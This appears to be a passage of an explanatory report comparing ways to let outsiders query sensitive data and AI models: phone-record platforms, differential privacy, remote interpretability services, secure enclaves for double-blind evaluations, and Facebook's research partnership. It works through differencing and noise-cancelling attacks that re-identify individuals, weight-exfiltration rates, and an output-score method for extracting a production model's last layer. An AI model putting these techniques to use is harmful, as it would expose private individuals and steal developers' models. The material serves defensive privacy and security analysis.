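Continuing would have cost about as much again. In 2018 the project team sought €500,000 to €700,000 for the technology, the same amount for governance, and about €500,000 for each new country or industry. The team hoped to reach ten more countries by 2025. Instead, the founders asked Flowminder in early 2020 to take over the work with mobile operators.

### Flowminder's version in Haiti

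Flowminder's *OPAL programme*, which AFD and the Hewlett Foundation supported, combined its FlowKit software with a web platform and a national committee from civil society. Basic figures would be free, and users would pay for more detailed ones, which would reduce dependence on donors. In May 2021 Flowminder was setting up the programme in Haiti, with Digicel, and in one West African country. The Haitian dashboard appeared in July 2023, and Flowminder opened the data platform more widely a year later. An ethics committee independent of both Flowminder and Digicel monitors how people use the data, according to Flowminder's *Introducing Haiti's Mobility Dashboard for social good*.

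This version has given outsiders something they can use, but it is further from the original idea. Flowminder calculates monthly estimates of population and movement for users to consult. This version also depends on a steady supply of records. Digicel's supply stopped in June 2025, and although Flowminder later restored it, the data for June to October are missing. Flowminder's *Haiti, we're back* says that no call records were reaching "our servers" during the interruption. Those servers may well be on Digicel's premises, as the one in Nepal was on Ncell's, but OPAL's original design did not require such a transfer.

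Flowminder now describes its approach as built on OPAL but no longer uses the name for its own programme. Data-Pop Alliance uses the name OPAL for a platform that helps responders prepare for floods in Senegal. Data-Pop Alliance's *OPAL for Public Data and Good* describes a system that combines satellite images, sensor data and information from communities, and uses AI to produce recommendations. A $350,000 grant was meant to bring the system to a full first version.

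### Why a minimum group size is not enough

A minimum group size stops the most obvious misuse. If a system rejects every count below 15, nobody can ask whether one particular woman was near a clinic on Thursday evening. But two permitted questions can give the same information. Suppose a neighbour saw her make a call near antenna 118 at 06:52 on Tuesday and another near antenna 342 at 10:17, and no other customer fits both observations. The neighbour asks:

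- How many customers used the clinic's antenna on Thursday evening? The answer is 412.
- How many customers used the clinic's antenna on Thursday evening, leaving out anyone who used antenna 118 at 06:52 and antenna 342 at 10:17 on Tuesday? The answer is 411.

Both counts are far above the minimum, but they differ by one person, so she used that antenna. If both had been 412, it would mean she had not. This is a differencing attack, and it works because a few places and times are enough to single out most people.

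OPAL's library would make this attack difficult, because a reviewer would probably reject an algorithm with such an odd exclusion. But an ordinary population count can still be risky if users draw their own boundaries. Someone could count the phones in a district at night, then count them again without the antenna that serves one isolated farm.

Such weaknesses are common in practice. *Anonymization* (Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 35 websites on which US states answered questions about health data. Nine were open to differencing. A system could in principle check each new question against every question it has already answered, but for some kinds of question this takes too much computation to be practical. Even refusing to answer can reveal information. The system also cannot detect whether two users are sharing their answers.

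### Differential privacy and its budget

Noise offers a better defence if there is enough of it. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much is enough. It compares the answers a system would give with and without one person's data. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A randomised system *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

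P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Including a person's records can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.11, and at ε = 1 it is 2.72. If an answer would have a 20% chance without the woman's records, adding them can raise that to at most 22% at the stricter setting, or 54% at the looser one. The limit holds even if the attacker knows everything about everyone else in the data.

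A simple way to meet the standard is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes small values more likely than large ones. Its scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the answer, which is 1 for a count of people.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the noise | 10 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 14 | 1.4 |
| 95% of answers fall within | ±30 | ±3 |
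| That range as a share of a count of 3,162 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| That range as a share of a count of 20 | 150% | 15% |

At ε = 0.1, the neighbour's two counts might come back as 405 and 423, and the noise would hide the difference of one between the true counts. The ministry would still get a good answer about journeys to Dakar, but someone studying a village of 20 people would learn almost nothing.

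The neighbour could ask the same question many times and average the answers, since independent errors tend to cancel out. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the ε of every answer. The table shows what happens at ε = 0.1 per answer.

| Times asked | Standard deviation of the average | Total ε | Greatest change in likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1 | 2.7 times |
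| 100 | 1.4 | 10 | 22,026 times |

After 100 answers the formal protection has practically gone. An operator can therefore set a limit on the total privacy loss, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when users reach it. Gadotti and colleagues cite a suggestion that safe values should not exceed ln 3, or about 1.1. At 0.1 per answer, that would allow about 11 questions. Repeating a stored answer adds nothing to the total, but every new question about the same people does. If users might share answers, they also have to share the budget, so one ministry's idle questions could use up what an epidemiologist needs later. Somebody has to decide whose questions matter most, and an ethics council might be a reasonable choice.

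Differential privacy gives large groups little protection. Its guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the group, so if ε is 0.1 for one person, it is 0.5 for a family of five and 500 for 5,000 refugees in one district. An operator must therefore decide separately which tables are too dangerous to produce.

### Attacks on systems with weaker noise

Many organisations would like to add less noise and answer unlimited questions. Aircloak, a company that named Telefónica among its partners, sold a system called Diffix that promised both. Diffix suppressed very small groups and added noise for each condition in a question, such as "aged 37". Part of this noise depended only on the condition, and the rest also depended on exactly which people the question selected. Repeating a question produced the same noise, so it could not be removed by averaging the answers.

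*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) found that attackers could use the noise itself to learn private information about people. Suppose an attacker knows five facts that together single out a man, and wants to learn whether he is ill. The attacker counts the healthy people who match four of the facts, then repeats the count excluding anyone who also matches the fifth. If the man is ill, neither count includes him. Both counts cover the same people, so nearly all the noise is identical and cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other, leaving noise with a variance of 2. If he is healthy, only the first count includes him, so much of the noise is different and the variance rises to 12. A large gap between the answers therefore suggests that he is healthy.

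One pair of answers is weak evidence, but the attacker can collect more pairs by rewording the conditions without changing their meaning. In tests on four real datasets, a refined version of this attack inferred secret facts with 93% to 97% accuracy, using a median of 304 questions per person. Another version needed at most 32 questions and was right 92% of the time, though it worked on only 55% of people. So a cap on the number of questions would have to be very low to help.

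The attackers included members of the Imperial College team that built OPAL, and AFD supported their work too, so they were hardly neutral about rival designs. But they published their code and data, and other groups also broke early versions of Diffix, which its makers later revised. Researchers also found a way to remove the noise from TableBuilder, the Australian statistics bureau's census tool, and recover exact counts.

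A system without differential privacy can still be safe. Gadotti and colleagues note in their 2024 review that exact local election results could in theory reveal someone's vote, yet few people would want to keep the results secret. They recommend combining formal guarantees with tests against real attacks. Software can now design some of these attacks automatically. Its attacks have matched or beaten those designed by experts, but it handles only a limited range of questions.

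### What the noise costs in an emergency

Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock (2023), in *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response*, measured how much accuracy an operator would lose by adding this noise to daily tables of journeys. They used records of about 7 million people in Afghanistan over 305 days in 2020, and also set every count below 15 to zero. For journeys between provinces, the median error was 6 trips, or 2.5%, at ε = 0.1 and zero at ε = 1.

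They then simulated an epidemic in which officials impose restrictions wherever a model estimates that more than 20% of people are infected. The table shows how often officials would make the same decision with the noisy data as with the exact data. The ranges cover outbreaks that start in different places.

| ε | Decisions by province | Decisions by district |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90–98% | 64–83% |
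| 0.5 | 96–99% | 72–91% |
| 1 | 97–99% | 77–91% |

The noise does little harm to decisions about provinces, but it could mislead officials quite often when they make decisions about districts. Results were also worse for an outbreak in Hirat, which had 3,733 outgoing trips a day, than for one in Kabul, which had 18,602. Protecting everyone's privacy therefore does more harm to decisions about places with few people or few phone users. The comparison leaves out the errors already present in phone data, so even a score of 100% would not mean that officials had made the right decision.

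Choosing where to send aid was easier. Kohli and colleagues used records from the 2015 battle of Kunduz in Afghanistan and a 2008 earthquake in Rwanda. With the noisy data at ε = 0.5, they identified the three main areas of displacement with 90% to 100% accuracy and undercounted total trips by 3% to 8%. The minimum group size caused this undercount by removing small flows. Stronger noise reduced the undercount because it lifted some of those flows above the threshold.

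These figures carry a weaker guarantee than the one defined above, because the noise hides a single trip rather than everything about a person. Someone who makes ten trips uses ten times as much of the budget as someone who makes one. To protect the whole person, the operator has to limit how many trips each customer contributes and increase the noise to match. For Kunduz, this raised province-level error from about 2% to 15–18%, although it made little difference in Rwanda.

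Over 305 days, the average Afghan customer made 14 trips between provinces and 52 between districts. At ε = 0.5 per trip, the total ε is 7 for provinces and 26 for districts. Kohli and colleagues take a total of 7 to mean that an attacker can learn at most seven times as much, but under the formula the limit is e⁷, or about 1,100 times. The average customer would pass the suggested maximum of 1.1 after about seven weeks of province tables or two weeks of district tables. A single week of tables after a disaster is much easier to justify. The average total was 0.13 for provinces and 0.87 for districts in the Kunduz data, and 0.77 and 1.44 in Rwanda, though frequent travellers would lose more privacy than these averages suggest.

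The practical danger may be much smaller than these limits suggest. Kohli and colleagues also tried to work out from the exact tables whether a given person was in the data. Their attack ranked someone who was in the data above someone who was not about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the noise lowered that score by 3% at most, and in some tests not at all.

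## Running outside researchers' code on a model they cannot copy

OPAL's founders wanted researchers to send code to an operator's records and get back only the answers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service at Northeastern University in Boston, does much the same with AI models. Researchers write an experiment on their own computers, and NDIF runs it on a model in a data centre and returns the values they asked for. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tested a second system, which also hides an evaluator's test questions from the company that owns the model.

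### An experiment on a shared server

The US science agency NSF supported NDIF with a $9 million grant because academics had few ways of seeing what happens inside a large model. Secrecy was part of the reason, but many researchers also could not easily run the large models that were free to download. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips, spread over several machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, even though much better models were free to download by then.

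Researchers write their experiments for NDIF with NNsight, a free programming library. One published example uses Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher picks a component in layer 16 and sets three of its thousands of neurons to 10 at the last word of the prompt. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

Before these instructions run, NNsight turns them into an intervention graph, a list of operations that also records where each one connects to the model's own computation. If the researcher has chosen to run the experiment remotely, NNsight sends the graph as a text file to NDIF, which already has the model in memory. NDIF runs the model as far as layer 16, replaces the three values and completes the computation. It then sends back the output, which the researcher has marked to be saved. Activations from the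 other layers stay on the server unless the researcher asks for them too.

An experiment can read a value in layer 10 and use it to change layer 16, but not the reverse, because the model has finished with layer 10 by the time it reaches layer 16. Researchers can also ask for gradients, which show how a small change in one value would affect the output, or train small additions to the model. OPAL required three approvals for every new algorithm, whereas NDIF's users can write a new experiment whenever they like.

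The graph changes only a single run, so the next user gets the original model and many people can share one copy. Garçon, a tool Anthropic built for its own staff, lets them attach arbitrary code to a model, which makes sharing a copy unsafe. Each user therefore needs a separate one, which is expensive. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, NDIF was also faster than loading the model on a researcher's own machines for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

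### Which models NDIF hosts

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell among the available models. Researchers can also have other models, including checkpoints, loaded on demand. NDIF's *Get Started* also lists several versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

The service is free, but users have to register. NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts it to people in education and research who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator, though anyone in the world may use NNsight on their own hardware. Some developers set terms for downloading their models, and NDIF gives access to those models only to users the developer has authorised.

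All these models have public weights, so NDIF has not yet had to keep any weights secret. It gives users a copy of the shared parameters to work with instead of direct access, which stops one user from spoiling the model for the others but does not protect the weights from theft.

A company could not install the same system unchanged for a closed model, because an outsider who collects enough activations can work out the weights. It would have to decide which values may leave the server. The intervention graph would help, since the server receives the full list of operations before it runs anything. The company could refuse to return raw activations and allow only summary figures. NNsight can already calculate such figures on the server. In one speed test, it returned only the difference between two output scores.

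Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt their system and still keep model weights secret. A 2024 memo from the Bau Lab, the group behind NDIF, similarly presents NNsight as a way to examine a model "without taking custody of the weights". Secrecy of this kind is plausible, but NDIF's record is not evidence for it, because NDIF's users have never had a reason to steal the weights.

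### Secure enclaves and attestation

Whoever runs a server like NDIF's can normally read the prompts that researchers send. This is a problem for evaluators, because test questions that end up in a model's training data inflate its later scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leakage in about half of 31 models. Evaluators have usually relied on contracts and on companies' promises not to log their questions. A secure enclave adds some technical protection.

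An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, which derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine processor. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an administrator who copied the memory would get only unreadable data. The processor destroys this key when the enclave stops.

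Encryption alone would not protect the evaluator, since the program inside the enclave could send her questions to the company. She needs proof of which program is running, and the chip supplies it through attestation. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the software does. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes. The evaluator builds the same software from its published source code, calculates the hashes herself and compares the two sets. She also includes a new random number in her request, so nobody can reuse an old report. She releases her questions only if everything matches.

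Two millionaires could use an enclave to find out which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances to each other. They would agree on a short program that takes both balances, reports who has more and deletes everything. Each would check the hashes before entering a balance.

These guarantees depend on the chip and on how carefully people use it. The evaluator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider not to collude against her. If the secret numbers leak from the chip, the chain of proof fails. Researchers have also found ways to extract data from earlier enclaves, for example by inducing faults or observing side effects of the computation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security audit of enclaves that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages. It advises developers to measure all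 critical data, never trust anything unmeasured, and test what happens when a component misbehaves.

### From a rehearsal in 2024 to a real model in 2026

OpenMined first tried this for AI evaluation in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used public stand-ins. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's confidential questions.

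Each side first uploaded a mock version of its asset to OpenMined's software, PySyft, so that a researcher could write and test the evaluation code without seeing the real assets. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI computing. After the checks, the model and the questions travelled to the enclave over encrypted connections. Only the researcher who had started the evaluation got the results, and the enclave then shut down.

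The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and steps done by people took the other 96% or so of the time. The pilot was useful practice, but a leak would have harmed nobody, and the researcher could see the model's entire architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not reach the central milestone of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

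Google DeepMind took that step in 2026. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way. It was one of Google's smaller models and was already publicly available. AVERI, an institute that works on independent AI evaluation, used prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had processed before. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

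Attestation works if both sides can read the code. That was not a problem with GPT-2, but the code that runs Gemini is itself a trade secret. OpenMined's answer is to let each side black out passages of its code, as long as those passages use only operations from an agreed list. These are basic steps, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave, so each side knows that the other's hidden passages are harmless.

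Google could not fully meet this condition. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only operations from public libraries would have taken too much engineering work, so some of it remained closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not exactly reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

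In these tests, the evaluators had to trust Google not to cheat on purpose. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider would need the chip manufacturer's help to cheat, but here Google was the cloud provider and also verified the proof, and it was the company that was not supposed to see the prompts. The evaluators did have good protection against accidents, such as a forgotten log file ending up in a training set, and test questions probably leak more often by accident than through deliberate cheating.

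Trask and colleagues' 2026 report gives no scores for Gemini, so the tests are evidence about the method, not the model's safety. The evaluators also had only black-box access. An enclave could also run experiments on activations, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggested adding NNsight to the system. No published test appears to have done this with a closed model.

Size is another limit, because the tests ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes and would need at least 25 such chips for the weights alone. Google and its partners want to try clusters next, but the timing of messages between many chips could reveal something about the model. The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%. Legal work and code review take much more time, as they did when Flowminder negotiated with Vodafone Ghana. Charnock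 and colleagues also point out that all parties have to be online at once.

If the prompts are hidden, the company would not notice an evaluator using the model to plan a cyberattack. It can limit this risk by choosing its evaluators carefully and approving their code, but it cannot check the log for suspicious questions, as a phone operator can when outsiders query its records. That was one of the main checks that made remote access to call records acceptable. Even so, interest in the method is growing, and the US standards agency NIST plans to use PySyft for evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of sensitive data.

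### How long it would take to copy a model out

Results have to leave the server or the enclave, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in them. The company can reduce this risk by limiting how much data goes out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The company does not need to understand what is in the results or foresee how a thief might disguise the weights.

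If the server releases at most 100 megabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years. At that rate, copying the four LLaMA models, which Shawn Presser's link could deliver in about 18 minutes, would have taken six and a half years.

A thief can speed this up by compressing the weights first, a risk that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines. The table is based on the purely illustrative assumption that a model can be shrunk to a tenth of its size and still be worth stealing.

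| Daily limit | One terabyte, uncompressed | The same model at a tenth of its size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 gigabyte | 2.7 years | 100 days |
| 10 gigabytes | 100 days | 10 days |

A model that took even 2.7 years to steal would be badly out of date. But the limit has to apply to all users combined. If 100 people each had their own allowance of 100 megabytes and pooled what they received, they could copy the uncompressed model in 100 days. The limit also doesn't stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the building. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* still counts upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

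A limit of 100 megabytes a day, or roughly 17 million English words, is plenty for evaluators who only read answers. A popular chatbot sends out far more, so a limit this strict would suit a separate server for researchers better than a public service. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the answers to ease this problem, because text generally shrinks much more than weights do.

Interpretability researchers would reach the limit sooner. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers outputs 4,096 numbers for every word or part of a word. A short text of 1,000 such pieces would produce about 131 million numbers, or 262 megabytes, which is nearly three days' allowance. Researchers would have to do most of their analysis on the server and take out only their conclusions.

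A volume limit works for weights because small pieces of them are worth little, but a single line of call records can identify a customer. A line such as "antenna 118 at 06:52, antenna 342 at 10:17, the clinic on Thursday evening" is so short that 100 megabytes could hold over a million of them. Operators therefore have to check the content of each answer, as OPAL was designed to do. AI companies also need some checks of this kind, since one sentence can reveal a secret about how they trained a model.

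### What output scores revealed about hidden layers

A model's hidden width is an even shorter secret, because it is a single number. Before a language model chooses its next word, its last layer scores every word or part of a word in its vocabulary. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and the hidden width is the length of that list. The vocabulary may have tens of thousands of entries, while the width may be only one or two thousand.

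Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four words, and an outsider can see all the scores for three prompts.

| Prompt | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 6 | 7 | −5 |

The score for "fish" is always the sum of the scores for "cat" and "dog", and the score for "bird" is always their difference. The four scores therefore contain only two independent numbers, which suggests that the hidden width is two. The outsider has also learned how the last layer combines those two numbers into four scores. Some ambiguity remains, because internal values of 2 and 3 with weights of 1 would give the same scores as internal values of 4 and 6 with weights of one half.

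Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that the same reasoning worked on commercial models. For less than $20 in fees, they recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048), apart from the ambiguity just described. They also found the exact width of the more widely used gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

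OpenAI had approved the test in advance, according to the researchers' plain-language summary, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Companies did not show customers the full list of scores, but the researchers could calculate it using other functions in the companies' programming interfaces. Real scores contain small errors, so the researchers counted only the independent directions in which the scores varied by more than a tiny amount.

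The researchers told the companies about the attack before publishing it. The conference version of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports that OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then added defences that blocked the attack or made it more expensive. The direct damage was small because nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, but this was the first time outsiders had extracted exact parameters from a production language model through ordinary customer access.

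Researchers are still refining the method. Many models rescale their internal numbers just before the last layer, which leaves a trace in the shape that the scores form, and this trace removes more of the ambiguity. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains this refinement and finds that the scores can also reveal an unusually narrow layer just beneath the last one.

A daily volume limit would hardly have slowed the attack. For a model with a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000, an outsider needs at least 2,048 full lists of scores, or about 102 million numbers. At two bytes per number, sending them under a limit of 100 megabytes a day would take just over two days. Withholding the scores protects the last layer better, but some evaluators need the probabilities calculated from them. A company could withhold the scores from the public but give them to a few evaluators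 whose contracts forbid them to reconstruct the model.

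## Facebook and Social Science One: a commission between company and academics

Facebook had much more at stake in 2018 than Ncell, which had little to fear from a map of where earthquake survivors had gone. Researchers wanted Facebook's records to find out whether the social network was harming elections. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, tried to address the risk to Facebook by placing a commission of academics, called Social Science One, between the company and the researchers.

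King asked Facebook executives for more data in March 2018 and left without a commitment. A few days later the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, and Facebook soon called him, according to Financial Advisor's *If You're a Facebook User, You're a Research Subject*. The scandal had begun with an academic who collected Facebook data as an app developer and sold it to a company, in breach of an agreement with Facebook. The scandal gave Facebook reason both to want credible outside research and to fear sharing data with academics.

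### Access for some academics, freedom to publish for others

King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, describe a conflict between access to company information and freedom to publish. A company may show consultants everything they need, including its internal systems and policies, but it will want to approve what they publish. It won't show that information to academics who insist on publishing freely. King and Persily proposed giving one group of academics access and another the freedom to publish.

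| | Sees confidential company information | Publishes without company approval | Paid by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company consultants | Yes | Usually not | The company |
| Core members of the commission | Yes | No | Foundations |
| Outside scholars | No, only the data released to them | Yes | Foundations |

The commission's core members sign confidentiality agreements and can ask about any product, policy or dataset relevant to the research. In return, they need the company's approval to publish anything based on this access, and they cannot apply for the grants. They use what they learn to pick questions that the company's data can answer. They can also turn down a proposal that touches on a lawsuit that outside scholars could not know about.

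Outside scholars apply in an open competition. Other academics review the proposals, ethicists comment on them, and the commission decides. Both the scholar and their university must sign the data use agreement, whereas Meta licensed LLaMA to individuals. Facebook had no say in who received data and no right to review papers before publication, while OpenAI's 2026 agreements with outside assessors let the company redact confidential information. Eight foundations with different political leanings paid into a single pool, so no scholar depended on Facebook or any one foundation for funding.

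The commission also had a duty to tell the public, without asking Facebook's permission, if the company broke the agreement. Publicity was its main way to put pressure on Facebook, because it could not force the company to release anything.

Facebook still kept considerable power. Facebook and the foundations jointly chose the commission's two chairs, and the general topic needed Facebook's agreement. The company could also block a project that would break the law, interfere with a lawsuit, violate privacy or harm its competitive position. It described the research as "entirely prospective", meaning that it would cover upcoming elections, so the focus excluded the 2016 US election, which had caused much of the public concern.

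King and Persily argue that no company would take part without such rights, and that few would support research designed solely to evaluate their own actions. This seriously limits the model's use for AI, because safety evaluators ask to do that kind of research. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, thought the design reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but doubted that it suited every kind of data.

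### Two months that became twenty

King and Persily expected to have data for researchers in about two months. By August 2019, more than a year after the programme opened, 83 scholars had won grants but could use only part of the data they had been told to expect. Some could not do their approved research at all. The foundations gave Facebook until 30 September to provide the main dataset, which covered web links people had shared on Facebook, and recommended winding down the programme if it missed the deadline (Nelson, 2019, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*). The Social Science Research Council, which administered the grants, promised to pay current researchers in full whether or not the data arrived.

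Facebook and the commission answered the foundations in a joint Social Science One statement, thanking them for supporting a "planned one year term" and saying the work would continue. The joint statement put the commission in an odd position, since it was supposed to report on Facebook's conduct. A source who knew about the discussions told BuzzFeed News more bluntly that Facebook had reduced the quality of the data while taking much longer than expected.

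Facebook missed the deadline, and the foundations decided not to extend their support. In December King and Persily joined the commission's European advisers in calling the situation "untenable" in a Social Science One statement. They said scholars had received only a light version of the dataset, which had extremely limited scientific value. The commission had now used its right to criticise the company publicly. Facebook released the full dataset two months later, but it had been working on the release for some time, so the criticism may not have made much difference.

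When the data came out in February 2020, King and Persily wrote that most of the twenty months had gone into negotiating with Facebook over privacy and the law. Facebook sometimes argued that European data protection law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission ruled out research on individual-level data, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but they acknowledged that Facebook, not they, had paid a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica. They asked regulators to create a clear legal exception for research, and even to make sharing compulsory.

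Although Facebook's chief executive had publicly backed the project, this delay was longer than the 13 months Flowminder and its partners needed in Ghana. Facebook also lacked the technical systems to share data on this scale, so dozens of its employees had to build them.

### What the noise and the sharing threshold hid

The dataset covered 38 million links that people had shared publicly on Facebook between January 2017 and July 2019, and showed how many people had seen, clicked and shared each one. It broke these figures down by month, country, age and gender, and for US users also by political leaning, which Facebook estimated from the pages they followed (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020, *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set*).

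King and Persily had thought that giving vetted researchers totals for each link, and monitoring their analyses, would protect users well enough. Facebook also wanted differential privacy, with noise that protected single actions, such as one click, just as the noise in Kohli and colleagues' Afghan tables protected single trips.

Besides hiding small groups, noise can distort findings about large ones. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many more shares a link gets for every 100 extra views. In a simple analysis with noisy view counts, the result is on average

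true effect × *V* / (*V* + *N*),

where *V* is the variance of the true view counts and *N* is the variance of the noise. If the true effect is four shares and the two variances are equal, the researcher will find only two. Someone who knows *N* can correct for this, and King helped to develop software for the purpose, but the corrected result is less certain than one from exact data. In more complicated analyses, noise can also exaggerate an effect or reverse its direction, as Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* warns.

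Facebook's second restriction was to leave out any link with fewer than about 100 public shares. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) found that this made fake news look up to four times as common as it was, because people were more likely to publicly share a fake story they had seen than a real one.

Suppose 25 of 1,000 clicks are on fake news, and the links that pass the threshold account for 60% of those clicks but only 20% of the others. The dataset would then contain 15 clicks on fake news and 195 on everything else, so the share of fake news would rise from 2.5% to about 7%. Software that corrects for noise does not fix this, because the missing links are not in the dataset.

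### The missing half of US users

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US figures covered only about half of its US users. It had left out everyone whose political leaning it could not estimate. Researchers said they had lost months of work, and some doctoral degrees were at risk. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* saying that their published results described only the users Facebook had included. Facebook told researchers that the data from other countries appeared accurate, according to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021).

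Nobody could have told from the dataset alone that these people were missing. If 800 US users had clicked a link and Facebook could not estimate the leaning of 400 of them, the dataset would show about 400 clicks, the same as for a link that only 400 people had clicked. Researchers had totals but no list of users, and adding up all the links would not have helped without an independent figure for how much Americans click on Facebook. They also had reason to expect small inconsistencies because of the noise. Even a digital signature like OPAL's would have proved that the figures came from Facebook, but not that they were complete.

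Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published separately about its most popular posts (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). Giglietto was one of the European advisers who had warned in December 2019 that all findings rested on trust that the platforms' data was complete. The advisers had asked for independent auditors to check the data.

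Comparing a dataset with an outside source can show that something is wrong without identifying the error. Allen and colleagues had compared Facebook's dataset with the browsing of a representative panel run by the research firm Nielsen. In a 2022 addendum to their note, they repeated the analysis with the corrected data. The table shows what share of clicks went to each kind of page in December 2018.

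| | Fake news | Other news | Not news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, all clicks from Facebook | 2.5% | 24% | 74% |
| Panel, only links in Facebook's dataset | 7% | 39% | 55% |
| Facebook's dataset, with the error | 10% | 38% | 52% |
| Facebook's dataset, corrected | 7% | 36% | 57% |

The second and third rows should have been about the same, but the figures for fake news were 7% and 10%. The missing users caused this gap, but it also had a plausible innocent explanation, since the two sources might have covered phones and desktop computers differently. The gap closed only when Facebook supplied the missing data.

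One researcher reportedly feared that Facebook was undermining the research on purpose. The corrected figures make this unlikely, at least for fake news, because the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. But an error in the company's favour would have been just as hard to find.

The commission was supposed to prevent this. King and Persily had written that it would certify to other academics that the data were legitimate, and both are named among the creators of the dataset. Someone inside Facebook could have compared the number of US accounts in the calculation with the number on the platform. The commission's core members had the right to ask for such a check, but that kind of right is of little use unless somebody has the time and technical skill to audit the company's code.

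### Independence by permission

The next large project gave outsiders more influence over the research but less direct access to the data. In early 2020 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, began planning a study of its effects on that year's US presidential election. King and Persily recommended Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to lead the academic team, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker recruited other members of Social Science One.

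Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. Some participants stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a time, and others saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. The academics controlled the research design and the interpretation. Meta's researchers kept the data on individual users and ran the analyses, while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched the work on a shared screen.

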